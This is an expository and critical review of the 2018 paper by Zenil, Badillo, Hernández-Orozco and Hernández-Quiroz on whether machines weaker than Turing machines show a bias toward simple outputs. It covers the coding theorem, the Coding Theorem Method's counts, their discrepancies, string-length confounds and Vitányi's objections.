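# Simplicity bias in machines weaker than Turing machines: the 2018 result of Zenil, Badillo, Hernández-Orozco and Hernández-Quiroz

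## Algorithmic probability and the question of weaker machines

A computer that runs randomly chosen programs produces strings with a short description, such as a long row of zeros, far more often than strings without any pattern. For a universal computer, which can run any program, this has been a theorem since the 1970s. In *Coding-theorem like behaviour and emergence of the universal distribution*, Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2019) asked whether machines too weak to run every program show the same bias toward simple outputs. They found a faint bias in the weakest machines they tried and a stronger one in machines with more computing power.

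Hector Zenil, Liliana Badillo, Santiago Hernández-Orozco and Francisco Hernández-Quiroz posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in November 2017. The *International Journal of Parallel, Emergent and Distributed Systems* published it online in 2018 and in the issue of 4 March 2019 (volume 34, issue 2, pages 161–180), so citations may date it 2017, 2018 or 2019.

### Complexity as program length

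A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite number of states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and simulates that machine. For a fixed universal machine U whose programs are strings of bits, the Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string s is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output s.

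The first million binary digits of π have low complexity because a short program computes them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because a program can hardly do better than list them. Most strings have a complexity close to their length, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are fewer than 2^(u+1) programs of u bits or less, so fewer than 2^(u+1) strings have a complexity of u or less. Therefore, among strings of any given length, fewer than one in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

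The programs of U also have to be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The set {0, 10, 110, 111} meets this condition, but adding 11 would break it, because 11 begins both 110 and 111. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, describes a machine with no end-of-input marker, which reads one bit at a time and halts when it has read enough. If fair coin tosses supply the bits, the machine reads a particular program p, of |p| bits, with probability 2^(−|p|). Since no program begins another, the same sequence of tosses cannot produce two programs, so the probabilities can be added and their total never exceeds 1. Without the prefix-free condition, the sum could grow without limit, because the 2^n strings of length n have a combined weight of 1 for every n.

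The algorithmic probability of s is the chance that U outputs s when its program comes from coin tosses:

AP(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p for which U outputs s.

Every program for s contributes, and each extra bit halves a program's contribution. Over all strings together AP adds up to less than 1, because some tosses start computations that never halt. (Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a semimeasure.)

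The distribution over strings that AP defines is called the universal distribution because, for every computable probability distribution P, there is a constant c > 0 such that AP(s) ≥ c·P(s) for every string s. The constant depends on P but not on s. Someone who does not know which computable process produced some data can therefore use AP in place of the true distribution, and AP will understate the probability of the data by at most a fixed factor. Ray Solomonoff introduced algorithmic probability in the 1960s with prediction in mind. Zenil and colleagues quote the word "miraculous" at the start of their abstract, from *The miraculous universal distribution* (Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi, 1997).

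### The coding theorem

Leonid Levin's coding theorem ties K and AP together. There is a constant c, the same for every string, such that K(s) and −log₂ AP(s) differ by at most c. In the usual shorthand:

K(s) = −log₂ AP(s) + O(1).

Halve the probability of a string and its complexity goes up by one bit, give or take the constant.

Half of this has a short proof. A shortest program for s has length K(s) and is one of the programs in the sum, so AP(s) ≥ 2^(−K(s)). Taking logarithms gives −log₂ AP(s) ≤ K(s).

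The converse, K(s) ≤ −log₂ AP(s) + c, is not obvious, because a string might be probable only because a huge number of long programs produce it. Suppose that 2^80 programs of 100 bits output s and that no shorter program does. Together they give s a probability of 2^(−20), although K(s) is 100. Under the theorem, this can happen only if c is at least 80, because a string with probability 2^(−20) must have a program of at most 20 + c bits.

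The proof constructs the short program. In Gács's version, a procedure runs all programs of U side by side, a few steps at a time, and keeps a running estimate of each string's probability. The estimate can only rise as more programs halt. Each time the estimate for s passes a new power of two, 2^(−k), the procedure reserves for s an unused piece of the line from 0 to 1, of length 2^(−k−1). The pieces for s add up to no more than AP(s), so the pieces for all strings fit on the line together. Each piece contains an interval made up of all numbers whose binary expansion starts with a particular bit string, and that bit string becomes a codeword for s. The shortest codeword for s exceeds −log₂ AP(s) by at most four bits.

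A decoder recovers s from its codeword by repeating the whole procedure until some string receives that codeword. The decoder is a program, so U can run it using a fixed number of extra bits. This last step requires universality, because the decoder has to simulate every program and U has to be able to simulate the decoder.

### The constant, and why nobody can compute K

K depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines, there is a constant c such that the complexities they assign to any string differ by at most c. This is because each machine can run programs written for the other using an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the string.

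An interpreter of a few thousand bits is negligible for a million-bit string, but it can outweigh everything else for a string of twelve bits, the maximum length in the main comparison by Zenil and colleagues. Gács notes that in the plain version of the theory, without the prefix condition, for any single string one can choose an optimal machine that gives it complexity zero. So the theory alone does not settle whether 0000 is simpler than 0110. The constant in the coding theorem causes the same problem.

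Neither K nor AP is computable. If a program could calculate K, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds n. The length of this second program grows only with the number of digits in n, so for large n the program is far shorter than n bits. This is a contradiction, because the string it prints has no program that short. Gács compares the argument to Berry's paradox, in which a phrase of a dozen words defines the smallest number that supposedly takes at least a hundred words to define.

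The same reasoning shows that no computable lower bound on K can grow without limit. By the easy half of the coding theorem, −log₂ AP(s) is a lower bound on K(s), and it grows without limit, so AP cannot be computable.

K(s) and AP(s) can only be approximated, each from one side. If we run all programs for longer and longer, the length of the shortest one found so far that outputs s gives an upper bound on K(s), and all those found so far together give a lower bound on AP(s). Both bounds converge on the true values, but nobody can tell in general how close they are, since that would require knowing which of the unfinished programs will ever halt.

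### Counting outputs instead of searching for programs

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, used the coding theorem in reverse. If frequent strings are simple strings, one can skip the search for a short program and count how often s comes out. Their Coding Theorem Method takes all Turing machines with two tape symbols and some small number of states, n, and starts each on a blank tape. If a machine halts, its output is whatever stands on the cells its head has visited. Write D(s) for the share of halting machines that output s. The estimate is then

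K(s) ≈ −log₂ D(s).

There are (4n+2)^(2n) such machines with n states, or 11 billion for four states and 26.6 trillion for five. Some never halt, so the count requires a limit on how long each machine runs. Earlier work had shown that any four-state machine still running after 107 steps will never halt. This limit is a value of the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest run of any halting machine of a given size. The value for five states was unknown at the time, so the team stopped those machines after 500 steps. They checked this cutoff on a sample of 12.3 billion machines, of which only 50 halted between step 500 and step 5,000.

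The five-state count gave 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to eleven bits and all but two of the 4,096 strings of twelve bits. The ranking looks sensible. Among strings of seven bits, 1111111 and 0000000 are the most frequent, while 1110100, 1101000 and the strings formed by swapping their 0s and 1s come last. The string 1011 has a share of about 0.0033, or 8.3 bits, and 10111011 has a share of about 0.00000046, or 21 bits.

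The coding theorem concerns one universal machine and random programs of every length, whereas the method gives equal weight to each machine in a finite set. The theorem therefore motivates the formula but doesn't prove it for this case, and some researchers have criticized the method. The method matters here because Zenil and colleagues used the five-state distribution as the standard of comparison for all the weaker machines.

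### Machines below the Turing machine

They ranked machines by computing power using the Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky devised in the 1950s to classify grammars. Each of its four classes of grammar matches a class of machine.

| Type | Machine | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, regular | Finite-state machine | A fixed number of states | Two states suffice to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s |
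| 2, context-free | Pushdown automaton | States plus a stack | Stacks every 0 and removes one for every 1, to check for a row of 0s followed by an equally long row of 1s |
| 1, context-sensitive | Linear-bounded automaton | The tape cells that the input occupies | Crosses off symbols in turn, to check for equally long rows of 0s, 1s and 0s again |
| 0, unrestricted | Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Runs any program it receives and answers yes if the program halts |

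Each machine can do the jobs in the rows above its own, but no machine in the first three rows can do the job in the row below it. The machines in those three rows are sub-universal, meaning they cannot simulate every Turing machine.

The machines in the hierarchy answer yes or no, but algorithmic probability is defined for machines that output strings, so the authors had to find a way to get strings from each level. At the lowest level, they used finite-state transducers, which write an output string as they read their input. They replaced linear-bounded automata with Turing machines that had a cap on running time.

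The coding theorem is not guaranteed to hold for such classes. Its lower bound, that a string's probability is at least 2^(−length) of its shortest description, holds wherever one can weight prefix-free descriptions by 2^(−length), because the shortest description is one term of the sum. Proving the upper bound, that the probability is at most a constant multiple of that value, requires a decoder that belongs to the class and can simulate every machine in it. No transducer can do this for the class of transducers, since a fixed number of states cannot keep track of the transition table of an arbitrarily large transducer.

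There is no universal transducer to serve as a fixed reference machine, so in *Finite-State Complexity and the Size of Transducers* (2010) a description of a string must include the transducer as well as its input. The string's finite-state complexity is the smallest combined length of an encoded transducer and an input that together produce it. Under a standard encoding, the paper's main theorem shows that for any limit on the number of states, some strings have minimal descriptions only with transducers that exceed it.

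A limit on running time creates a different difficulty. A decoder that runs every program for t steps needs far more than t steps itself, so it exceeds the limit that defines the class. Zenil and colleagues mention that Antunes and Fortnow, in work on time-bounded distributions, left open the problem of finding a counterpart of the coding theorem.

In a weaker class, then, a string could be frequent because it has many long descriptions, even if it has no short one. Counting can show how often this happens. The phrase "coding-theorem like behaviour" in the paper's title refers to an agreement between frequency and simplicity that is observed in the counts rather than proved.

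Zenil and his colleagues were partly interested in physical processes in nature, which have finite resources and degrade, and so may compute less than a Turing machine can. A bias that needed full universality might never appear in such processes. The researchers give the example of how cells read genetic sequences, strictly in one direction. They suggest modelling this with context-free grammars, and expect it to favour simple protein structures. The paper contains no biological data, and the choice of model is debatable because a transducer with a single state can copy a sequence letter by letter, without a stack.

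The other motive was practical. Every transducer halts, so a count over transducers is fast and needs no Busy Beaver values. If such a count ranked strings roughly as a count over Turing machines does, it would provide a computable estimate of complexity for short strings. Lossless compression programs, the usual tool, do badly on short strings because the decompression instructions take up more room than a string of a dozen bits.

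## How the output distributions were built, from finite-state transducers to Turing machines

Zenil and colleagues needed a frequency table for each level of the Chomsky hierarchy, but no single procedure worked for all of them. Transducers and Turing machines write a string and stop, so the team could count how often each string appeared. A grammar generates a set of strings rather than a single output. The memory available to a linear-bounded automaton depends on the length of its input, and these experiments gave the machines no input. The team therefore counted differently at different levels, and some of the differences between the distributions come from the counting method rather than from computing power.

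### Transducers

A transducer reads its input one bit at a time. For each state and input bit, its table gives a string to write, possibly empty, and the next state. The output is everything it has written when the input runs out.

Calude, Salomaa and Roblot (2011), in *Finite state complexity*, write such a table as a string of bits. An output of k bits takes up 2k + 2 bits of the code, and the next state adds bits only if it differs from the current one. The smallest transducer has one state, never writes anything, and has the code 0000. The identity transducer, which copies its input, has the code 01100100.

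Zenil and colleagues checked which of the 8,388,352 strings of 8 to 22 bits consisted of a transducer's code followed by an input. The encoding must mark where the code ends and the input begins. In the search procedure that Calude, Salomaa and Roblot describe in *Finite-State Complexity and Randomness* (2009), a marker bit follows each bit of the code, which doubles its length. The 2018 count fits this scheme, in which the smallest transducer takes up 8 bits and the identity transducer 16. In total, 91,818 strings (about 1.1 percent) passed the check, including one of 8 bits, 2,814 of 18 bits and 46,332 of 22 bits. The program then ran each valid transducer on its input and recorded the output.

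The 18-bit case is small enough to follow in detail. Multiplying the published probabilities by 2,814 gives whole numbers of pairs:

| Output | Pairs | Share | −log₂(share), in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 2,330 | 82.8% | 0.3 |
| 00 | 76 | 2.70% | 5.2 |
| 000 | 56 | 1.99% | 5.7 |
| 0 | 52 | 1.85% | 5.8 |
| 0000 | 36 | 1.28% | 6.3 |
| 00000 | 12 | 0.43% | 7.9 |
| 01 | 6 | 0.21% | 8.9 |
| 000000 | 2 | 0.07% | 10.5 |
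| 0101 | 2 | 0.07% | 10.5 |

Swapping 0s and 1s leaves the counts unchanged, so 11 also has 76 pairs and 10 has six. The transducers produced no other strings. The smallest transducer accounts for 1,024 of the empty outputs, because its 8-bit code leaves ten bits for the input and it outputs nothing for any input.

One can check the rarer counts by hand. The identity transducer outputs 01 from 01, and the transducer that flips every bit outputs it from 10. A third transducer writes 01 for each 1 and nothing for each 0, so it outputs 01 from both inputs. A fourth does the same but writes 01 for each 0 and nothing for each 1, which brings the total to six pairs of transducer and input. The string 0101 requires a transducer that writes 01 in a single step, so it has only two pairs, the third transducer reading 11 and the fourth reading 00.

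Of the 484 non-empty outputs, 468 contain a single symbol, repeated up to six times. The other 16 are each 01, 10, 0101 or 1010. The distribution therefore has a coarse bias toward simple strings, but shorter strings are not always more frequent, since 00 appears more often than 0.

With more bits available, the bias starts to look more like the one the coding theorem describes. At 22 bits, the ten-bit string 0101010101 comes from 12 pairs and the three-bit string 001 from only eight. A transducer that writes 01 in one step produces the longer string from a few input bits, while 001 has no repetition that could be used this way. The six-bit strings without a repeating pattern come from two pairs each, one with the identity transducer and one with the transducer that flips every bit. Both transducers have 16-bit codes, which leave exactly six bits for the input, so patternless strings of five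 bits, which are fairly common at 21 bits, are missing at 22.

The transducers in this range also make little use of their states. The first one with two states appears at 16 bits. *Finite-State Complexity and the Size of Transducers* established by brute force that every string of up to 23 bits has a shortest description that uses a one-state transducer. A one-state transducer replaces each 0 with one fixed string and each 1 with another, and has no memory of earlier input. The lowest level of the experiment is therefore closer to a test of substitution rules than of finite-state machines in general.

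### Finite-state complexity

Finite-state complexity, the second measure at this level, uses the same encoding. Write T_σ for the transducer with code σ, and |σ| for the length of the code before any doubling. In symbols, the complexity of a string s is

C(s) = min(|σ| + |p|), over all codes σ and inputs p for which T_σ outputs s on reading p.

Calude and colleagues proved an invariance theorem for finite-state complexity, C(s). For any transducer with code σ₀, let C₀(s) be the length of the shortest input that makes it output s. Then C(s) ≤ C₀(s) + |σ₀| for every s. Unlike the invariance theorem for Turing machines, this one needs no interpreter, because C(s) is the smallest combined length of code and input over all pairs that produce s, including σ₀ and its shortest input.

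Applying the theorem to the identity transducer gives C(s) ≤ |s| + 8. Since every transducer halts, this bound makes C computable by trying every pair of transducer and input with a total length of up to |s| + 8 bits and taking the length of the shortest pair that outputs s.

The drawback is that transducers compress weakly. A row of n zeros has a Kolmogorov complexity of roughly log₂ n bits, since a program need only contain the number n and a loop. A transducer can't count to n and writes at most a fixed number of symbols per input bit, so a long row requires either long outputs in its table or a long input. The best compromise takes between 2√n and 4√n bits, up to rounding and a constant. For a million zeros, that is at least 2,000 bits.

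Short strings hardly compress at all. Zenil and colleagues computed the complexity of all 511 strings of up to 8 bits, including the empty one. For 480 of them, they found no description shorter than the identity transducer plus the string itself. (Their table lists the bit-flipper, whose code is equally long.)

The figure of 480 is too high, however, because the search goes through pairs in order of encoded length, which counts the transducer's code twice. It can therefore stop at a pair that does not minimise |σ| + |p|. For example, the identity transducer describes 0000001 in 8 + 7 = 15 bits. A transducer that writes 00 for each 0 and 1 for each 1 has a 10-bit code and produces the same string from the input 0001, for a total of 10 + 4 = 14 bits. With the codes doubled, the totals are 23 and 24, so the search finds the longer description first. Even after such corrections, copying remains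 the best option for most strings this short.

### Context-free grammars

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols, beginning with a start symbol. The rules X → XX and X → 0 can turn the start symbol X into any non-empty string of zeros, and adding X → 1 makes every non-empty string of bits possible. The rules determine which strings a grammar can produce, but how often it produces a string such as 000 is undefined unless the rules also have probabilities.

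Zenil and colleagues instead counted how many grammars could generate each string. They listed grammars in order of size, using a 1977 method by R. M. Wharton, and allowed only rules that replace a symbol with either two symbols or a single bit. This produced 298,233 grammars with up to 26 symbols besides 0 and 1, of which they kept the first 40,000. They then used CYK, a standard parsing algorithm, to check substring by substring whether each grammar could produce each string on a list.

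Of the 40,000 grammars, 5,508 can generate 000000 and 2,688 can generate 01. These shares are not a probability distribution, because each grammar adds one to the count of every string it can generate. The counts for just the 20 strings in the published table add up to 70,893, far more than the number of grammars. Treating the shares as probabilities anyway would give 2.9 bits for 000000 and 3.9 bits for 01.

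The test also makes few distinctions between strings. The table contains six strings of zeros, with counts from 5,131 to 5,536, and 14 strings that mix 0s and 1s, with counts from 2,688 to 2,818. The string 01 has a slightly lower count than the longer 00110. Strings of zeros do not become rarer as they get longer, because any grammar that can double a symbol can usually keep repeating it. The authors acknowledge that long trivial strings are over-represented and suggest correcting for length.

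The candidate strings came from the Turing machine counts. Any other strings the grammars could generate were not counted, so this level could only lose strings relative to the machines above it.

### Turing machines with a time limit

For the context-sensitive level, Zenil and colleagues ran the four-state Turing machines of the Coding Theorem Method with limits of 27, 54, 81 and 107 steps, and counted only the machines that halted within each limit. The total they give, 44,079,842,304 machines, counts the same 11,019,960,576 machines once for each limit. They label the results "LBA", for linear-bounded automaton.

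A time limit restricts memory, because a head that takes t steps visits at most t + 1 cells, but a memory limit does not restrict time. A machine with four states and ten cells of two symbols has 4 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 40,960 possible configurations, and it may pass through thousands of them before it halts or starts to repeat itself. A linear-bounded automaton can run this long, but a limit of 107 steps would stop it early.

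A more basic difference is that a linear-bounded automaton's memory grows with its input, so the class can handle inputs of any length. A constant limit on a finite set of machines with no input yields a finite list of results, which even a finite-state machine could store. Zenil and his colleagues rank the capped machines strictly between grammars and full Turing machines, and offer the cap as an approximation. The four runs directly measure how the output distribution of one set of Turing machines fills in as slower machines contribute to it.

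Most of the strings come from machines that halt early. Machines that halt within 27 steps produce 847 different strings of up to 12 bits, and those that halt within 54 steps produce 1,225. The limit of 107 steps is the Busy Beaver value for four states, so it excludes no halting machines. The highest "LBA" level is therefore the same as the full four-state distribution, with 1,302 strings.

### The full distributions and machines that never halt

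For Turing machines, the top level of the hierarchy, the team reused existing counts. The counts for four-state machines come from *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011), and those for five-state machines come from Soler-Toscano and colleagues.

Soler-Toscano's team needed to simulate only 4 in 11 of the 26.6 trillion five-state machines, those whose first step moves the head to the right and into a new working state. They reversed the output strings to get the results for machines that start to the left, and calculated the results for machines that halt at once or never leave the first state. Of the machines left to simulate, about 42 percent have no instruction that leads to halting, so the program discarded them without running them. It also detected many that keep moving in one direction forever. Running the rest took 18 days on 25 processors.

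Their limit of 500 steps for these machines leaves some doubt about the rarest strings. From a curve fitted to the running times, they estimated that about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷³ of halting machines would need longer. This estimate was far too low, because 50 machines in their sample, almost 2 in 100 million of those that halted, did so after step 500. A share that small is negligible for common strings, but the rarest string in the distribution has a share of only about one in a billion, so a few missed machines could change its rank.

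Zenil and colleagues also tried models with no halting state, to see whether requiring a machine to halt affects the distribution. Some were cellular automata, rows of cells that all update at once, each according to its own value and those of its neighbours. The team ran all 256 rules in which a cell depends on itself and one neighbour on each side, and all 65,536 rules that include one more neighbour. They also ran all 4,096 two-state Turing machines without a halting state and a sample of 65,536 three-state ones. Because these systems never halt, the experimenter has to choose when to read the output. The count can then include strings that would only be intermediate steps in a halting machine.

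### Averaging over reversed and complemented strings

Reversing a string or swapping its 0s and 1s changes its Kolmogorov complexity by at most a small constant, because a short routine can undo either operation. The raw counts can still differ for accidental reasons, since a Turing machine may start on a tape of 0s or a tape of 1s, and a list of grammars cut off at 40,000 may include a grammar but not its mirror image. In the grammar data, 0010 has a count of 2,692 and its reverse, 0100, has 2,742.

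To remove such accidents, Zenil and colleagues added up the counts for a string, its reverse, its complement and its reversed complement, then divided the sum so that they all had the same value. The strings 0010, 0100, 1101 and 1011 form one such group. The group for 0000 has only two members, 0000 and 1111, because reversing either string leaves it unchanged. They argue that this adjustment is not artificial, since running every machine on both kinds of tape would give complementary strings equal counts anyway.

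The averaging reduces the independent evidence, because the 8,190 strings of up to 12 bits fall into only 2,142 groups, and two models automatically agree within each group.

### How many strings each model produced

The published totals cover strings of 1 to 12 bits:

| Level | Model | Different strings |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Transducers, by shortest description | 294 |
| Regular | Transducers, by frequency | 1,038 |
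| Context-free | 40,000 grammars | 496 |
| Stand-in for context-sensitive | 4-state Turing machines, up to 27 steps | 847 |
| Stand-in for context-sensitive | 4-state Turing machines, up to 54 steps | 1,225 |
| Stand-in for context-sensitive | 4-state Turing machines, up to 81 steps | 1,286 |
| Unrestricted | 4-state Turing machines, all that halt (107 steps) | 1,302 |
| Unrestricted | 5-state Turing machines, up to 500 steps | 8,190 |

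The last figure includes the two twelve-bit strings that never appeared in the output, so it should be 8,188. Other discrepancies are harder to resolve. Zenil and colleagues write in one passage that they tested the grammars against 155 strings, and elsewhere against all 1,302 strings from the four-state machines. Only the larger number is compatible with the 496 strings in the table.

The two transducer totals, 294 and 1,038 strings, also conflict. According to a figure caption, the two measures cover the same strings and differ only in the values they assign (12 distinct values for shortest descriptions and 34 for frequencies), so the totals should be equal. The distributions printed for the separate lengths, from 8 to 22 bits, contain only about 140 different strings in total. The choice of total affects the ordering of the models, because the transducers would produce more than twice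 as many strings as the grammars if the total is 1,038, but fewer if it is 294.

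## How well the weaker machines matched Turing machines, and what the match proves

Zenil and colleagues ranked the strings in each distribution from most to least frequent and correlated each ranking with that of the five-state Turing machines. Ranks make the models comparable even though their frequencies have different denominators, such as 40,000 grammars or all halting machines.

One of their captions names Kendall's coefficient, τ, as the measure. It takes every pair of strings and checks whether both rankings put the same string first:

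τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings have τ = 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. If there are no ties, τ = 0.6 means that 80 percent of the pairs are in the same order and 20 percent in the opposite order.

### Which models came closest

The correlation generally rose with computing power. Transducers were furthest from the five-state machines, grammars were closer, and Turing machines with a time limit were closer still. The team plotted the coefficients but did not list them, and acknowledged that the ranges for some models seem to overlap.

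The trend reverses near the top, where the full set of four-state machines matched the five-state ranking less well than the same machines with an earlier cutoff. The authors were not surprised, because the machines that halt within 27 steps already produce the most frequent strings, whose ranks settle first. Slower machines add rare strings, whose ranks are less stable. A model's score therefore depends partly on which strings it produces, and a high score is easier to get if the model produces only common ones.

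They also report that the time-limited machines can reach a correlation of 1 with Turing machines. This must happen if the comparison is with four-state machines, because at 107 steps the two sets contain the same machines.

Two standard measures of randomness ranked near the bottom of the scale. Shannon entropy correlated best with the transducers. In its simplest form, it depends only on the shares of 0s and 1s, so it gives 010101 and 011010 the same value. Compress, a program that replaces repeated substrings with dictionary entries, did slightly better and came closest to the grammars. Compress is poorly suited to strings this short. Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, reports that lossless compression sorts twelve-bit strings into only two to four clusters, while the Coding Theorem Method sorts them into 36. The 2018 paper describes the Turing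 machine counts as a major improvement over compression, but the standard of comparison was itself a Turing machine count.

The results for models that never halt don't fit well with the idea that more computing power gives a closer match. Some cellular automata are universal, yet as a group these models stayed close to Turing machines with a short time limit, even when the team added states. The proposed explanation is that they over-produce strings that a halting machine would stop too early to produce. If so, the rule for reading the output can matter as much as computing power.

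### The strings that weak models miss

Each model failed to produce the strings ranked most complex under the next stronger model. Transducers and grammars produced some long, simple strings early, called "jumpers" by Zenil and colleagues, but not the complex strings at the tail of the Turing machine distribution.

The transducers missed some twelve-bit strings partly because the experiment was small. A patternless string of twelve bits needs 28 bits in total, 16 for the code of the identity transducer and 12 for the input, but the experiment stopped at 22. With a limit of 28 bits, the transducers would have produced every twelve-bit string. Size also matters for Turing machines, where adding a fifth state increased the number of strings produced more than sixfold.

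Among the strings that transducers produce, finite-state complexity takes only 12 different values and frequency only 34, so the rankings contain many ties. Zenil and colleagues therefore conclude that transducers have very little discriminatory power.

### The 60 percent claim

Zenil and his co-authors write in their abstract that algorithmic probability can account for up to 60 percent of the simplicity bias in even the weakest model. They repeat the figure in their conclusions, but give no formula for it in either place. They also do not define the bias as a quantity that could be divided into explained and unexplained parts. Zenil later extended the claim to every level of the Chomsky hierarchy, again without a calculation.

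The figure is probably a rank correlation of about 0.6 for the transducers, since the paper measures agreement by correlation. This inference is less certain because a caption gives the transducers' Kendall correlation only as "below 0.9".

A Kendall correlation of 0.6 would mean that four in five pairs are in the same order in both rankings, compared with one in two by chance. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.6 would mean that one variable predicts 36 percent of the variance in the other, not 60 percent, because the share is the square of the coefficient. Neither correlation would establish a cause. One can derive the transducer frequencies entirely from the way the transducers are encoded, without mentioning a universal machine, and the two rankings may agree because both depend on something else.

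### String length

String length is the obvious possible explanation for the match. Two models can agree simply because both tend to produce short strings more often than long ones.

A correlation of 0.6 could arise from string length alone, without any sensitivity to patterns. Suppose two models rank the 8,190 strings of 1 to 12 bits, both putting shorter strings first but ordering strings of equal length at random. They would agree on every pair that differs in length, which is about two-thirds of all pairs, and on about half of the rest. This gives τ ≈ 0.67. (Spearman's coefficient, the other common rank correlation, would be about 0.86.) The baseline for the transducers would be somewhat different, because they produced only some of these strings.

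Small Turing machines sort strings mainly by length. In the distribution Zenil prints for three-state machines, every string ranks above all longer ones, except that 0101010 and 1010101 rank above four six-bit strings. Finite-state complexity is also almost a measure of length. In the published results, 252 of the 256 eight-bit strings have the same value, 16, although a search in the right order would lower the value for some of them.

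Comparing only strings of the same length removes the effect of length. The 2018 paper doesn't report correlations of this kind, but the published counts allow a small check with four-bit strings. The table below groups strings with their reversals and complements, and averages the two available grammar counts for the 0010 group. The Turing machine column uses the three-state distribution, so the five-state ranking could differ.

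| String | Share of three-state Turing machines | Transducer–input pairs at 22 bits | Grammars, out of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0.000968 | 1,010 | 5,480 |
| 0010 | 0.000699 | 4 | 2,717 |
| 0101 | 0.000651 | 74 | Not listed |
| 0001 | 0.000527 | 4 | 2,810 |
| 0110 | 0.000510 | 4 | Not listed |
| 0011 | 0.000321 | 4 | 2,736 |

All three models rank 0000 first, but their rankings have little else in common. Of the 15 pairs of strings, the transducers and the Turing machines order eight the same way and one the opposite way, and the transducers leave six tied. Five of the eight matching pairs include 0000. The grammars rank 0010 last of the four strings listed for them, while the Turing machines rank it second, though the grammar counts differ by only a few percent.

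For grammars, the length problem probably lowers the correlation with Turing machines instead of raising it, because grammars produce a surplus of long rows of zeros. Zenil and colleagues expect that correcting for length would raise the correlation, but they did not apply a correction.

### The symmetry averaging

Averaging over reversed and complemented strings is a smaller worry. Each string has at most three partners among the 8,190, so pairs of partners hardly affect the coefficient. The averaging smooths out accidental differences in the raw counts, which probably raises the correlations a little. It also gives a frequency to a string that a model never produced if the model produced its mirror image.

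### The dispute over the yardstick

Even a perfect match with the five-state machines would show agreement with algorithmic probability only if the five-state distribution approximates it. Paul Vitányi, co-author of a standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, argues in *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?* (2020) that nobody has shown this. He criticizes the Coding Theorem Method and does not mention the 2018 paper, but his argument bears on it because the paper compared the weaker machines with a distribution produced by that method.

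Vitányi's main objection concerns the constant in the coding theorem. The constant includes the length of a complicated decoder used in the proof, and he puts the total at "much larger than, say, 100 bits". He takes the method's complexity estimates to be below about 20 bits, although some of Zenil's figures reach about 38. An error term of 100 bits could rearrange the whole ranking.

Other researchers' figures for a related constant, the difference between two reasonable programming languages, are also large. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) collect several in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* Kolmogorov expected hundreds of bits, and Levin hoped a careful choice of language could reduce it to several tens. John Tromp designed a very compact language in which the universal program takes 425 bits. For everyday programming languages, a rough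 analogy with the size of old interpreters suggests 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

However, a large constant in a proof is only an upper limit on the error. Bauwens and colleagues also describe a machine, suggested by Joseph Miller, on which every string has exactly one program of each length, starting from the length of its shortest program. For that machine, complexity and the logarithm of probability differ by at most one bit. The machine is artificial and unrelated to small Turing machines, but it shows that the true gap can be tiny. Vitányi's argument therefore removes the guarantee behind the estimates but does not show that they are wrong.

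Zenil replies that his team never claimed to have the constant under control, or even that the invariance theorem applies to the method's reference machine. This concedes the mathematical point, but it is hard to reconcile with the website of the team's complexity calculator, which describes the constant as having been estimated to "apparently be under control". He adds that compression programs, which Vitányi has long used to approximate complexity, also have large constants and cannot exploit patterns other than repetition. That criticism of compression is fair, but it doesn't validate the Turing machine counts.

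Vitányi also points out that a universal machine need not be optimal, and that the invariance theorem holds only for optimal ones. Suppose a machine accepts a program only if the program is written twice in a row. The machine can still run every computation, but every complexity doubles, so the gap between the doubled and normal values grows without limit. Doubling doesn't change how strings rank by complexity, but Zenil discusses a variant that would, in which the machine multiplies each complexity by the number of 1s in the string.

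Zenil answers that such machines are contrived, and that nobody knows whether a natural model could behave this way. His best evidence is a comparison of Turing machines, cellular automata and Post tag systems, which rewrite a string by deleting symbols at one end and adding symbols at the other. The three models' output distributions have similar shapes and rankings, especially for frequent strings. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the field, called the agreement a sign that the choice of machine matters less in practice than people had feared. The published plots compare strings of the same length, either five or six bits, so length cannot explain the match. But the plots cover few cases, because grouping mirror images and complements leaves only 10 different strings of five bits and 20 of six.

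A second test compares each string's estimated complexity with the number of instructions used by the first machine that produces it. The estimate rises from 2.5 bits for one instruction to 37.6 for ten. Frequent strings thus tend to need fewer instructions, as the coding theorem would suggest. String length probably contributes to this pattern, because longer strings tend to need more instructions. The test also covers only one type of machine.

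Vitányi's last objection is to a formula that gives the i-th Turing machine a weight of 1/i. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so these weights cannot be probabilities. Zenil replies that the values from each round of counting add up to 1, and that the total exceeds 1 only if one adds separate rounds together. The objection does not affect the 2018 comparison, whose reference values are counts divided by the number of halting five-state machines.

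Vitányi concludes that the method is "only suggestive and cannot be proved correct", and he is right about its numerical values. Zenil has evidence for a narrower claim, that several natural models rank common short strings similarly. The 2018 correlations remain valid as comparisons between sets of counts, but attributing the agreement to algorithmic probability requires the step that Vitányi disputes.

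### Coding theorems with a time limit

A proof for weaker machines would make such a yardstick unnecessary. Antunes and Fortnow left the time-bounded case open in 2005. By 2018 there were partial answers, which Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024) review in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*. Levin proved a version in 1986 for distributions whose cumulative probabilities a fast algorithm can compute. Antunes and Fortnow proved one in 2009 for all samplable distributions (those from which a fast randomised algorithm can draw strings), but they needed an unproved assumption about removing randomness from algorithms.

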